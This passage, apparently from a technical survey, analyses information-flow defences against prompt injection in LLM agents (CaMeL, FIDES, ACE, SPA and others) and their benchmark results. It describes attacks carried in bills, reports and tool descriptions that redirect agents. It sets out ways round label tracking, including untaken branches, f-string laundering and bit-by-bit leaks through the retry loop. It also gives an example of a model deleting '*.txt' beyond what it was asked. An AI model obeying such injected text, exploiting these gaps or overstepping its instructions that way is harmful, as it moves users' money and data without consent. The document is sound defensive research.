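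Policies of this kind are harder to write for a whole task than for a single call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. No single tool call violates that rule, so a function that checks calls one at a time has no natural place to enforce it. Each check also happens only when the plan reaches that call, so if a plan pays two bills and the policy refuses the second payment, the first has already gone out.

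### Trying again after an error

Language models make programming mistakes, so CaMeL doesn't give up when a plan fails. The harness reports the error to the privileged model, which writes new code, and the interpreter runs that. If $q$ is the user's request and $e_i$ is the error from attempt $i$, the first two plans are

$$P_1 = \text{plan}(q), \qquad P_2 = \text{plan}(q, P_1, e_1).$$

$P_1$ cannot depend on the bill, but $P_2$ can, because $e_1$ can. If the plan tries to convert the bill's total into a number and the total is text, Python's usual error message quotes that text. Passing the message on unchanged would show the attacker's words to the model that must never read them. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL censors error messages for this reason. Even a fully censored message shows that the attempt failed, and whether it failed may depend on the bill or the balance.

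### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark Debenedetti had also led. At its launch, *AgentDojo* (2024) contained 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes four simulated settings for the tasks: an office workspace, a bank, a travel agency and the chat service Slack. In each setting, the benchmark puts its attacks where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. An agent's *utility* is the share of user tasks it completes, and its *security* is the share of attacks it withstands. Ordinary code checks both by inspecting the final state of the simulation, for example to see whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

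According to the abstract of the revised CaMeL paper, CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks "with provable security", against 84% for an agent with no defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as much more secure than filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text, with a modest loss of utility. The loss depends heavily on the policies, though. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, turning on the policy checks halved its utility.

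Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, but neither seems to result from a fault in the interpreter. Garby and colleagues explain both. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker had written. Debenedetti and colleagues place that case outside their threat model, since the agent did what the user asked. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation contained the string used in the benchmark to detect a successful attack.

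A high security score on AgentDojo is weaker evidence for the interpreter than it looks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking suite and found that 97 need a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attack that needs `send_money` can't succeed through a plan that only summarises transactions. Willison's original pattern generally stops those attacks without any metadata, which leaves 47 combinations that test the metadata tracking. The attacks are also fairly simple, as *AgentDojo* acknowledges. They try to make the model obey injected instructions, so they would not reveal a leak through the interpreter's rules for branches.

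### What CaMeL promises

Debenedetti and colleagues claim "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". The guarantees are that untrusted data cannot influence the plan's control flow and that the policies restrict where data may go. Willison considered this the first defence he had seen that claimed such strong guarantees, and he liked that it did not depend on another model to detect attacks.

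The first part is too strong if taken literally, because the bill's total helps determine which branch of the plan runs, and that is control flow. The bill cannot add a branch or a tool call to $P_1$, but this protects the user only if the plan is sensible. In Garby and colleagues' reruns with the policies off, the privileged model sometimes handled a request to follow a file's instructions by writing a loop that called whichever tool the file named, so the file's contents determined the actions even though the plan was fixed in advance.

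With its policies on, CaMeL can block such a plan, but then it cannot do the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data. A planner that is not allowed to read untrusted data cannot plan required steps that appear only in that data, as in the AgentDojo task with the landlord's notices.

The second part depends on somebody writing good policies and keeping them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues say that prompt injection is not fully solved. They worry that users who must approve many actions will start approving everything. Willison shares this worry and mentions that security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

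The CaMeL paper has no soundness theorem for the interpreter, although its abstract uses the phrase "provable security". Debenedetti and colleagues call formalisation a "crucial direction" for future work. Until then, only the Python implementation defines what CaMeL's metadata means.

### Branches and strings

Garby and colleagues studied that implementation in 2026 and found several places where its tracking fails, including branches that a run does not take. If a plan sends an email only when the account balance exceeds a threshold, CaMeL blocks the email because the condition depends on a secret. But a plan can set a variable inside the branch and send the email later. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the assignment runs, which is the weakness that Fenton's program exploits.

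Strict mode does not seem to close this gap. A monitor that followed only data would have let the first email through, so the behaviour that Garby and colleagues describe already includes tracking conditions. But this tracking covers only the branch taken. The bill-paying plan happens to be safe because it assigns `note` in both branches.

Either a no-sensitive-upgrade check or a hybrid monitor would stop the leak. A hybrid monitor is more practical in CaMeL than in a browser because the CaMeL interpreter has the full text of $P_1$ before execution starts.

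The second gap needs no branch at all. Garby and colleagues report that inserting an untrusted value into a string literal makes it trusted. Python programmers do this constantly, by writing a variable in braces inside a string:

```
send_money(f"{iban}", amount, note)
```

If the interpreter treats the new string as trusted, the recipient passes the first rule of the policy, whatever the bill contains. This is an explicit flow, which even simple taint trackers try to catch, so tagging conditions in strict mode does not prevent it. This gap may be the most worrying in practice, because an honest model could easily write that line. It should also be the easiest to fix, by giving the string the metadata of everything inserted into it.

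### One bit, many times

The third gap is the retry loop, which runs as ordinary Python outside the interpreter, so neither mode can track what passes through it. Each new plan starts with clean metadata, even though errors from earlier plans helped shape it. A monitor's rule for `eval` would instead run $P_2$ under the label of $e_1$. Applied strictly, this rule would make the loop sound, but if the error depended on both the bill and the balance, the label would be {U, S} and the policy would refuse almost any payment $P_2$ attempts.

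Termination-insensitive guarantees tolerate the one bit that a failed attempt can reveal, but they assume that the program runs once. Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, examined what happens when an attacker can run it again with different input. In these two programs, `h` is secret and the attacker chooses `l`:

```
while h = l do skip
while h & l do skip
```

The first program hangs if the attacker's guess is right. Finding an 8-bit secret this way may take up to 255 guesses. In the second, `&` compares the two numbers bit by bit, so the attacker reads the secret in eight runs by setting one bit of `l` at a time. Both programs pass the usual type checks.

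Birgisson and Sabelfeld define what the attacker learns as a set of values that remain possible. Let $c(h, l)$ be what the attacker observes, counting a run that never finishes as an observation. After trying every input, the attacker knows that the secret lies in

$$K_h(c) = \bigcap_{l} \{\, x : c(x, l) = c(h, l) \,\}.$$

Each run contributes one set to the intersection. For a program that hangs whenever `h` is not zero, all the sets are the same, so the attacker learns nothing by repeating the run. For both programs above, the intersection contains only the secret.

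They tried this on a program that had passed the checks of Jif, a version of Java with information-flow types. It leaked about one bit per second on a modest desktop computer. At that rate, leaking a credit card number would take less than a minute, compared with weeks for the single-run leak that Askarov and colleagues measured.

Something similar could happen with bills. Suppose a cautious plan pays only if the amount is at most half of the balance, and the balance is a whole number of euros below 16,384. A company that sends a bill for 4,096 euros learns from whether the money arrives whether the balance was at least 8,192. Each further bill can halve the remaining range, so fourteen bills are enough to find the exact balance. (A payment lowers the balance, but by an amount the company knows.)

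CaMeL's retry loop allows a leak to be repeated within one request, without waiting for the next bill. Garby and colleagues point out that a program driving the loop could rerun a leaking plan and recover an entire secret one bit at a time. An attacker would still need the privileged model to write plans that test a different bit on each attempt. An honest model has no reason to write such plans, so the attack is hard to carry out through a bill alone. But safety then depends on the model's good behaviour, which CaMeL was appealing for not relying on, and on how well the harness censors its errors.

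Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy is a type system in which data that is both secret and under the attacker's control cannot affect whether a program finishes. All runs together can then reveal at most one bit beyond what the policy permits. In the bill-paying plan, `amount > balance / 2` has the forbidden label, {U, S}. CaMeL's metadata is sufficient to apply such a rule inside the interpreter, but the rule can't be applied in a loop outside it, where values carry no metadata.

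Debenedetti and colleagues had already acknowledged that information passes through the retry loop. Garby and colleagues mention no response from them on the other two gaps.

The retry loop is also the only place where CaMeL runs code that the model wrote after the agent had handled untrusted data. Garby and colleagues describe the open problem for such agents as finding a sound guarantee for arbitrary programs that generate and run code as they execute. CaMeL runs such programs, but no theorem covers it. Two months after CaMeL, Costa and colleagues published an agent with theorems that cover only one fixed loop.

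## 2024–2025: proofs for one fixed agent loop

The basic agent loop, the code around the model, fits in about a dozen lines. The first formal guarantees for agents come from proofs that describe those lines exactly and treat the model and the tools as unknown functions, so the proofs still hold when a newer model replaces the old one.

### A planner that reads only trusted data

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, published such a proof six months before CaMeL. They start from the ordinary agent. Given the request $q$, the steps so far and their outputs, the model $M$ produces the next step $s_i$, which names a tool $w_i$ and its input $x_i$:

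$$s_i \leftarrow M(q,\; s_1 \dots s_{i-1},\; o_1 \dots o_{i-1}), \qquad o_i \leftarrow w_i(x_i).$$

Every output feeds into every later step, so an attack can take effect long after the agent reads it. In one of their examples, the user asks the agent to read a report, send it to Alice and delete it. The report contains an instruction that if the agent plans to delete a file, it should delete every file in the directory. The agent reads and sends the report as asked, then deletes everything in the directory.

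Their system splits the agent into three parts. A model called the planner writes one step at a time in a fixed format. An executor, which is ordinary code, runs the step. A security monitor stores the output and gives the planner a reference to it, such as `{Data_output:1}`. The planner can load the data behind a reference only if that data is trusted. The monitor checks each piece of an output separately, so if a search returns two budget emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the planner can still read the colleagues' emails.

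For the theorem, let $Q$ be all the information the agent can reach. Write $Q_1 \simeq Q_2$ when two such collections contain the same trusted information and may differ in everything else. The theorem states that for every request $q$ and every sequence of steps $\pi$,

$$Q_1 \simeq Q_2 \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_1] = \Pr[\pi \mid q, Q_2].$$

This is noninterference, stated for probabilities, with the sequence of steps as the trusted output.

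The theorem does not cover the data that the steps handle. A payment step contains the reference `{Data_output:2}` in place of an account number, so two runs on different bills can have identical steps and pay different people. The labels track only trust, so the theorem does not guarantee secrecy either.

The rule for failed steps seems to leave a gap even within the theorem's scope. When a step fails, the monitor requests another from the planner, and only successful steps enter the sequence. Suppose the planner chooses between two file converters, A and B, with equal probability, and a malformed bill makes A fail. The completed sequence then contains B with probability 1, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary bill, although the trusted information is the same. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks on a tool's availability, which may put this case outside their threat model, but the definition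 has no such exception. Costa and colleagues also remark that, despite the proof, the practical version of the system lets implicit flows taint its plans.

### The labelled loop in FIDES

Costa and colleagues call their own agent FIDES. Its planner is ordinary code, unlike the one above. It takes its current state $\sigma$ and the latest message $m$, and returns a new state and an action:

$$P(\sigma, m) = (\sigma', \text{action}).$$

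There are three possible actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. A separate loop carries them out. In simplified form, the version with labels is:

```
loop(state, data, message):
    state, action = planner(state, message)
    if action is Query(history, tools):
        reply = model(history, tools)
        label(reply) = label(history) ⊔ label(tools)
        loop(state, data, reply)
    if action is Call(f, args):
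        if not policy(action): abort
        data, result = f(data, args)
        label(result) = label(f) ⊔ labels of args
                        ⊔ labels of all data f may read
        give all data f may write the same label
        loop(state, data, result)
    if action is Finish(answer): return answer
```

Here `label(f)` is the label of the model's decision to call the tool, and `data` stands for everything the tools share, such as mailboxes and files. What each tool may read and write must be known in advance. The loop relabels everything the tool may write, even the parts the tool leaves unchanged. This prevents the leak in Fenton's program from occurring inside a tool. Anything the tool may write but might leave unchanged must also count as something it reads, because otherwise an old secret could lose its label.

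The simplest planner keeps the whole conversation as its state and gives it one label, the join of the labels of all its messages. Like the current label in LIO, this label can only rise. Once the bill enters the conversation, every later tool call has the label {U}.

### Hiding results in variables

FIDES avoids this by comparing the label of each field in a tool's result with the label of the conversation. If adding the field would raise the conversation's label, the planner stores the field in a new variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In a list of bank transactions, for instance, the model might see the amounts and dates but only variable names for the subject lines. Willison's controller, by contrast, hid all untrusted content.

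To use hidden data, the model can pass a variable to a tool or call `query_llm`, which puts a question about it to a quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable. The caller can also specify a format, and *constrained decoding* then restricts the quarantined model to text that fits it. Here is how FIDES could handle the bill:

| Tool call | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file("bill-december.txt")` | `#file` | {U} |
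| `query_llm("Which account number?", #file)` | `#iban` | {U} |
| `query_llm("What total?", #file)` | `#amount` | {U} |
| `get_balance()` | `#balance` | {S} |
| `query_llm("Is the total large or normal for this balance?", #amount, #balance)` | `#note` | {U, S} |
| `send_money(#iban, #amount, #note)` | policy check | {} for the call itself |

The conversation keeps the label {} throughout. The note was an implicit flow in the original plan, but here it comes from a model that received both the amount and the balance, so the ordinary rule for replies labels it {U, S}.

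Before `send_money` runs, the loop looks up the variables and passes their labels to the policy. One of FIDES's example policies requires the call and all its arguments to be trusted. Another requires everyone who can read an outgoing message to have permission to read its contents. The first policy blocks the payment because of `#iban` and `#amount`, and the second blocks it because of `#note`. A less strict policy could allow an untrusted message to a trusted recipient, but it would still block this payment because the recipient's account number comes from the bill.

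When the choice of the next action depends on a variable's contents, the model can call `inspect`, which copies them into the conversation and raises the label accordingly. FIDES can make exceptions for answers with few possible values, such as yes or no.

### What the guarantee covers

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues claim that the labelled loop can enforce explicit secrecy. They assume that the model is a deterministic function but make no other assumptions about its behavior. They define explicit secrecy and prove a lemma about how the steps of a run compose, but the paper does not include a proof that the loop enforces explicit secrecy.

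To apply the definition to an agent, they treat the planner's state and the latest message as the command, and the data that the tools share as the memory. The function $g$ then describes how a run's steps change that data, and the public part of its result must not depend on any secret in the starting data.

Taken literally, this definition permits more than it should. Suppose the agent makes two calls:

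```
get_balance()                 returns "100"
send_message(payee, "100")
```

The function $g$ for this run puts the text "100" in the payee's inbox. It still puts "100" there if the starting balance is 200, because the second call's arguments are part of the command and stay fixed. The public data are the same in both cases, so the run passes even though the agent has sent the balance to a stranger. Schoepe and colleagues warned that explicit secrecy depends on which parts of a program count as data and which as control. Here the secret passes through the conversation, which counts as control.

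The loop would stop this leak, because the balance is labeled {S} and so is any reply from a model that has read it. The mechanism is therefore stronger than the property meant to describe it. Counting the conversation as data would bring the two closer, but the model also uses the conversation to choose its next tool call, and nobody can cleanly separate what a model copies from what it decides.

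The loop also allows some leaks. After inspecting the balance, the model could choose one of two public template files and pass it to `send_message` as a variable. The argument keeps the file's label, {}, so the rule for outgoing messages allows it. The payee then learns something about the balance from the choice of template. Explicit secrecy, by design, does not cover such flows.

To protect integrity, the loop runs a tool call only if the policy accepts the call's labels. Costa and colleagues argue informally that untrusted data therefore cannot have caused an action the policy requires to be trusted, because the model that proposed the action saw only trusted data. They do not define integrity formally. Wu and colleagues do, and their definition allows the model to behave randomly, but they give no corresponding definition for secrets.

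### Tests on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They paired each user task with every attack in the same setting, and marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent and 21 on FIDES, both without policy checks. With policy checks, no attack succeeded against either.

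The benefit of hiding data shows in the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Policy checks stop the basic agent from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks, because one untrusted result blocks much of what follows. FIDES loses far fewer tasks, and with checks on, its completion rate is on average 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. Without checks, FIDES does worse than the basic agent because GPT-4o often confuses variable names or fails to use `query_llm`. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handles variables better and raises FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to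 68%.

A better model cannot remove every obstacle, because some come from the tasks themselves. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. In their classification, 5% of the office tasks are not data independent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks, many of which require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

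The perfect security score is also limited because the policies in these tests did not check tool arguments, so a trusted call could presumably still have paid a thief's account. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. The formal loop aborts after a refused call, but the tested agent reported the refusal to the model and continued. Such a message can reveal something about the data whose labels caused the refusal, much like an error message in CaMeL's retry loop.

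*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that these defences reduce the number of actions users have to approve, a benefit that completion rates don't measure. It therefore measures the share of consequential actions that an agent can take without asking anyone. Microsoft has added experimental versions of FIDES to its Agent Framework and to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The Copilot version keeps a single label for the whole conversation and covers only selected tools.

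### What label should a model's answer have?

FIDES gives each reply the combined label of its prompt. This is safe for any model that carries nothing over from earlier calls, because data outside the prompt then cannot influence the reply. However, labels also spread to replies that never used the labelled data, a problem known as *label creep*. *Sightline* (2026) compares FIDES's rule with the opposite one, which treats the model's output as opaque and loses every flow through it. Hiding data in variables keeps the main conversation's label low, but label creep still occurs in each call to `query_llm`. For example, if one of fifty emails in a prompt is untrusted, the summary of all fifty is also labelled untrusted.

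Siddiqui and colleagues regenerate a reply from only the messages that influenced it, which Costa and colleagues note can give the reply a more permissive label. The regeneration matters because the analysis that picks those messages might be wrong. If it excludes the untrusted part $u$ of a prompt as having no influence, the agent uses $M(t)$, the model's reply to the trusted part $t$ alone. This reply contains nothing from $u$, even if the original did.

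But the decision to drop $u$ depends on $u$. An attacker may be able to word an email so that the analysis keeps it, which changes the reply's label from {} to {U}. Fenton's program exploits this kind of data-dependent label. The method can therefore support a claim about explicit flows, but noninterference would also require labeling the decision itself {U}. RTBAS, a 2025 system by Zhong and colleagues, similarly uses the model's internal attention scores or a second model as a judge to decide which labels to pass on.

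Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, study programs with model calls built into them. They write a call as

$$o = M(T[p_1, \dots, p_n]),$$

where $T$ is a prompt template and the program fills in the values $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Their tool fills each gap with a plausible value, runs the prompt, and asks three language models to describe how that value shows up in the output. The models choose from 25 descriptions, such as "translation", "binary decision" and "ignored", and a description counts if at least two of them choose it. The analysis drops an input only if all its descriptions fall into a group of four that indicate no influence. The output is tainted if any remaining input is.

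Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no classical soundness proof is possible, because nobody can observe how the model uses its input. They claim soundness relative to the descriptions, meaning that the analysis misses no flow if the descriptions never wrongly mark an input as having no influence. For security, the model's behavior on plausible values is weak evidence that this condition holds, because an attacker won't choose a plausible value. A model might ignore a customer's name in every ordinary run but follow a paragraph of instructions supplied in place of the name.

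They tested the analysis on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command. Human reviewers judged that attacker-controlled text could reach the operation from the input in 110 pairs. An analysis that assumes text always flows from the input to the operation finds all 110, but only 31% of its alarms are correct. In its best configuration, the new analysis finds 94% of the flows, and 73% of its alarms are correct. Only 7% of the inputs in their full collection qualified for dropping, so much of the improvement probably comes from a second stage, in which a model traces the output through the program's code. Missing 6% of flows may be acceptable when searching for bugs, but a proof about an arbitrary model cannot miss any, so it has to use the combined label.

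### When the model writes the control structure

The arguments for both agents proceed one step of a run at a time, and each step takes one of a few forms. The model can influence which step comes next but cannot add a new kind of step or change the loop's code. This assumption does not hold for an agent that runs generated programs.

One could add a tool called `run_code` and leave the loop unchanged. The loop would need a specification of what the tool may read and write, and for arbitrary code the only safe specification is everything the interpreter can reach. After one such call, nearly all the agent's data could have the label {U, S}. The loop would also check the policy only once, before the program starts, so it would not check any payments the program made. In Wu and colleagues' system, the whole program would count as a single step, so their theorem would not cover the tool calls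 inside it.

FIDES is a better option because its loop accepts any planner. A planner could keep the generated program in its state, run it, and pass each tool call to the loop, which would then check every payment. But the loop relies on the planner to label each action correctly. This is easy to verify for the short planners that Costa and colleagues wrote. A planner that interprets generated code must label values correctly through branches, functions and strings, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter fails there. Proving such a planner correct would require a rule for every construct in the plan language, including running new code that the model returns partway through.

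## 2025–2026: small plan languages checked before they run

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 make the plan language small enough that a checker can examine a whole plan before the agent calls any tool, much as Denning and Denning's compiler examined programs. A language with fewer constructs also has fewer rules for its designers to get wrong. The drawback is that a plan cannot run new code partway through a task.

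### The case against restricted Python

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, argue that CaMeL's plans inherit too much from Python. Python does not fix the type of a variable in advance, and an exception can divert a run away from almost any line. Python also has reflection, which lets a program pick a function by name while it runs. In

```
getattr(bank, action)(iban, amount)
```

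a checker can't tell which tool the plan will call. Tallam and Miller don't show a CaMeL plan that uses reflection, so this part of their criticism may apply more to Python than to CaMeL's subset of it.

They propose a small language with bounded loops, simple conditionals and labels in its types. Functions could not take other functions as arguments. A failing tool would return an ordinary value with an error field, so the plan would handle failure in code that the checker can analyze. Denning and Denning proposed much the same for overflow traps in 1977.

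Bounded loops still need care. This plan sends nothing secret, but the server can read the secret off its access log by counting requests:

```
for i in range(secret): fetch("ping")
```

Tallam and Miller propose capping or rejecting such loops. They recommend proving noninterference for the new language in a proof assistant, but they did not build the language or attempt the proof.

### ACE: a plan for tools that the planner has not seen

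*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, describes a working design. The paper was first released in April 2025 and presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. It assumes an attacker who can write a tool's description as well as its output. In one attack, a taxi app's description includes an instruction to use that app whenever the user asks for a competitor's fare.

ACE's planner never reads the descriptions of installed tools. It invents the tools that the user's request seems to need, such as a document loader, and writes a plan that calls them. A later stage matches each invented tool to an installed one and has a model write the conversion between their formats. The checker then examines the plan using the installed tools' labels.

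In Li and colleagues' language, a plan is a Python function called `main` in which every variable has a declared type. It may contain `if` statements, `for` loops over a range of integers, and `while` loops whose condition is a single variable. The language excludes `break`, lists, dictionaries, nested functions, `eval` and `getattr`.

The checker translates the plan into a notation with only three forms: a flow from some variables to others, possibly through a tool; two programs in sequence; and a program repeated any finite number of times. The notation has no `if`. The translation writes both branches one after the other and adds the condition as an input to every statement in them. The two conditionals in Fenton's program become, in effect,

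```
y <- x
z <- y
```

and `z` ends up secret whichever branch a run would take.

Loops take more than one pass, as a plan adapted from their example shows:

```
text = ""
for i in range(4):
    network_send(text)
    text = load_bank_details()
```

On the loop's first iteration, `text` is empty and public when the plan sends it, but on the second it contains the bank details. The checker finds this leak because it checks the loop body repeatedly until the labels stop changing.

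Each tool has one label, its clearance. The join of the input labels must lie at or below the clearance, and the result takes the clearance as its label. A tool cleared for medical records therefore returns data labeled "medical" even when the plan calls it only to get the time.

Taken literally, the published rule for tool results seems to leave a gap:

```
1  report = get_balance()
2  if sunny:
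3      report = get_weather()
4  send_email(report)
```

Line 1 gives `report` the label {S}. The rule for line 3 replaces that label with the clearance of `get_weather`, which is {}. The checker then accepts line 4, but on a cloudy day `report` still holds the balance. ACE's implementation may treat this case differently. Li and colleagues also say that variables must be immutable, which would rule out line 3, although their own examples reassign variables. Proving noninterference would have required them to resolve this. They offer no formal guarantee of soundness, because Python's run-time behaviour is too complex, and they suggest a purpose-built language that would make a noninterference proof possible.

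ACE's tests do not show whether its labels add security. On the InjecAgent benchmark, ACE never ran an attacker's tool in 1,054 cases. It called the tool the task needed in about 84% of cases with GPT-4o and about 61% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a second benchmark, it ran an attacker's tool three times in 2,000 trials, each time because the tool suited the user's request. On LangChain's tool-use tasks, which are graded on the final answer, it scored between 80% and 95% with GPT-4.1. Both attack benchmarks measure security by whether a forbidden tool ran, which a fixed plan prevents without any labels. An attack that swapped one account number for another would not have counted.

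### Policies about paths, and about everything else

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) uses an even plainer format. A plan is a JSON document in which each step names a function, its arguments, a variable for the result and the next step. Policies specify a source, a sink and a condition, and values carry no labels. For example, a policy can forbid data from `fetch_email` from reaching the body of `send_email` if the recipient is outside the company. An existing program-analysis tool such as CodeQL can search the plan for a forbidden path.

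This works well when the plan contains the recipient's address. In the bill-paying plan, the recipient comes from the bill, so a condition on the recipient can't be checked until the agent has read the bill. The checker must then either reject the plan or defer the check to run time. Meijer expects to need both static and run-time checks, and compares the run-time ones to Java's array bounds checks, which also happen while the program runs.

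Meijer also wants to catch plans that do harm without any attacker. A model asked to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` might write a shorter plan that deletes `*.txt`. Taint tracking would not flag this plan, because it involves no untrusted data. The plan also satisfies the obvious specification, that both files must be gone afterwards. He therefore adds a *frame condition*, which requires all other files to stay as they were. A theorem prover could then reject the plan.

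Meijer proves no theorem about his format and writes that its effect on how well agents answer has not been formally measured. In a 2026 talk, he proposed using Horn clauses (simple if-then rules) and automatic solvers to check plans against business rules, and argued that Python is unsuitable for this purpose.

A type system can apply similar checks to the harness. *LLMEffect*, Sen's 2026 entry in a student research competition at the programming-languages conference PLDI, labels the data that a program puts into model calls and gives the model's output a *typestate*, a type that changes as the program handles the value. A reply might begin as "raw" and become "validated" after a check, and a function that runs database queries would accept only validated text. The types enforce the order of the checks, but the programmer still has to make sure that each check works.

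LLMEffect also sets separate limits on an agent's productive steps and on its error-recovery loops. The limit on recovery loops would help against a leak like the one through CaMeL's retry loop, because five attempts that reveal at most one bit each cannot reveal a whole 32-bit secret. Sen describes the design and outlines an analyser for Python programs, but does not claim a soundness theorem.

### SPA: six kinds of step

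In *SPA*, published in August 2026, Girrens and Wang describe the smallest language of the group with a full set of label rules. A plan is a list of steps in JSON, and a step has one of six forms:

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | loads a value stored during an earlier request |
| `tool` | calls a tool |
| `q-llm` | puts a question about some data to the quarantined model, which must answer in a given format |
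| `display` | shows something to the user |
| `condition` | runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

A condition may compare two values or test whether a value exists. It can't use "and" or "or", so the planner has to nest conditions. Arguments may be constants, variables, fields of variables, or lists and objects built from these, but there is no arithmetic.

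Here is how the first line of the bill-paying plan looks:

```
{"type": "tool", "tool_name": "read_file",
 "inputs": {"file_path": "bill-december.txt"},
 "output": "bill",
 "intent": "read the bill that the user wants to pay",
 "output_semantics": "text of the December bill"}
```

In shorthand, the whole plan becomes:

```
1  tool   read_file("bill-december.txt")                -> bill
2  q-llm  "Find the account number and total" (bill)    -> found
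3  tool   get_balance()                                 -> balance
4  q-llm  "Halve this number" (balance)                 -> limit
5  condition  found.total > limit.half
6      true:   tool send_money(found.iban, found.total, "large")
7      false:  tool send_money(found.iban, found.total, "normal")
```

A language model now halves the balance, because the plan can't do the division itself. The payment also appears twice now. The plan can't choose the note first and pay afterwards, because a variable created inside a branch disappears when the branch ends.

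SPA uses one lattice for confidentiality and another for integrity. The integrity lattice puts the most trusted label at the top, so combining two values takes the join of their confidentiality labels and the meet of their integrity labels:

$$(c_1, i_1) \sqcup (c_2, i_2) = (c_1 \sqcup c_2,\; i_1 \sqcap i_2).$$

With two labels in each lattice, these pairs match the four sets used so far. For instance, {U, S} is the pair (secret, untrusted). Each tool has a limit on what it accepts and a separate minimum label for what it returns, which is finer than ACE's single clearance. Let `read_file` return at least {U} and `get_balance` at least {S}, and let `send_money` accept only {}:

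| Step | Label of the inputs | pc | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {} | {} | `bill` gets {} ⊔ {U} = {U} |
| 2 | {U} | {} | `found` gets {U} |
| 3 | {} | {} | `balance` gets {} ⊔ {S} = {S} |
| 4 | {S} | {} | `limit` gets {S} |
| 5 | {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S} | {} | both branches run under pc {U, S} |
| 6, 7 | {U} | {U, S} | {U, S} is above the limit {}, so the checker rejects the plan |

The pc also catches the loop that pings a server, because the body of a loop runs under the label of its collection.

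### What the small language makes easy

SPA rejects the plan before step 1, so the agent has not opened the bill. The decision depends only on the plan, the policies and the labels, so a refusal reveals nothing about the bill or the balance. A refusal from a monitor, by contrast, can reveal which branch a run took.

SPA's scope rules also make Fenton's program impossible to write, because it needs a variable that a branch may change and later code can read. Each variable gets a value only once along any path, and nothing a loop body creates carries over to the next iteration, so the checker needs only one pass where ACE needs several.

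A plan can still carry data out of a branch through the tools, for example by writing a file inside a secret branch and reading it afterwards. SPA's checker does not track what is in the file, so whoever configures SPA has to give `write_file` and `read_file` matching policies. Costa and colleagues' loop instead relabels everything a tool may have written.

The way the checker handles forbidden output may also leak information. When a `display` step would show data above the viewer's clearance, the checker replaces that item with a marker and lets the rest of the plan run. Inside a branch, the marker can leak information in the same way as a hybrid monitor's default value. This may rarely matter, since the viewer is normally the user the data belongs to.

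Girrens and Wang prove no theorem. They define a safe plan as one in which every step passes the checks, which leaves open whether the checks catch every way a secret can influence an output. Denning and Denning's compiler similarly lacked a proof until 1996. A proof looks quite feasible for Girrens and Wang's language, which has no endless loops and no functions as values. The induction that Volpano and colleagues used for their conditionals should carry over with little change. The proof would have to assume that each tool's output depends only on data its label accounts for.

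### One attempt per request

SPA calls the planner once per request. If the plan is malformed or unsafe, the request fails and SPA doesn't send the planner the reason. This removes the retry loop that remained in CaMeL, but SPA also fails every task that a second attempt would have completed.

*Quasar* (2025) describes a more lenient plan language. The model writes ordinary Python, and a compiler translates it into Quasar, which lacks Python's classes and inheritance. If the translation fails, the model can get feedback and try again. The feedback depends only on the program's text, and the agent has not yet run or read anything, so an attacker who controls the bill cannot influence the feedback. Agents using Quasar perform about as well on tasks as they do with plain Python, although the additional model calls can be slow.

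SPA could in principle do the same with its checker's error messages, which don't depend on any values from the bill or the account. Girrens and Wang reject this because the planner might keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. If the checker were sound, any plan it accepted would be safe, and the extra attempts would do no harm. There is no proof that it is sound, so their caution is reasonable.

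### Data that lasts until Tuesday

When an agent remembers earlier work, text an attacker planted in one task can also affect a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, then asks on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number and a planted instruction. If the planner reads the stored invoice on Tuesday, the instruction can change the plan.

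SPA splits each stored value into three records. The planner sees a description, which contains the value's format and an earlier planner's notes on intent and meaning. The value stays hidden until a `retrieve` step loads it along with its label. On Tuesday the account number is therefore still labelled {U}, and `send_money` still rejects it.

SPA lets a model write new code after the agent has handled untrusted data, as long as each new plan answers a new request and the model receives only descriptions. A small information flow from untrusted data to the planner remains, because SPA stores values only after a run succeeds. An attacker who makes Monday's run fail with a malformed invoice therefore changes which descriptions Tuesday's planner receives.

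### What the labels cost

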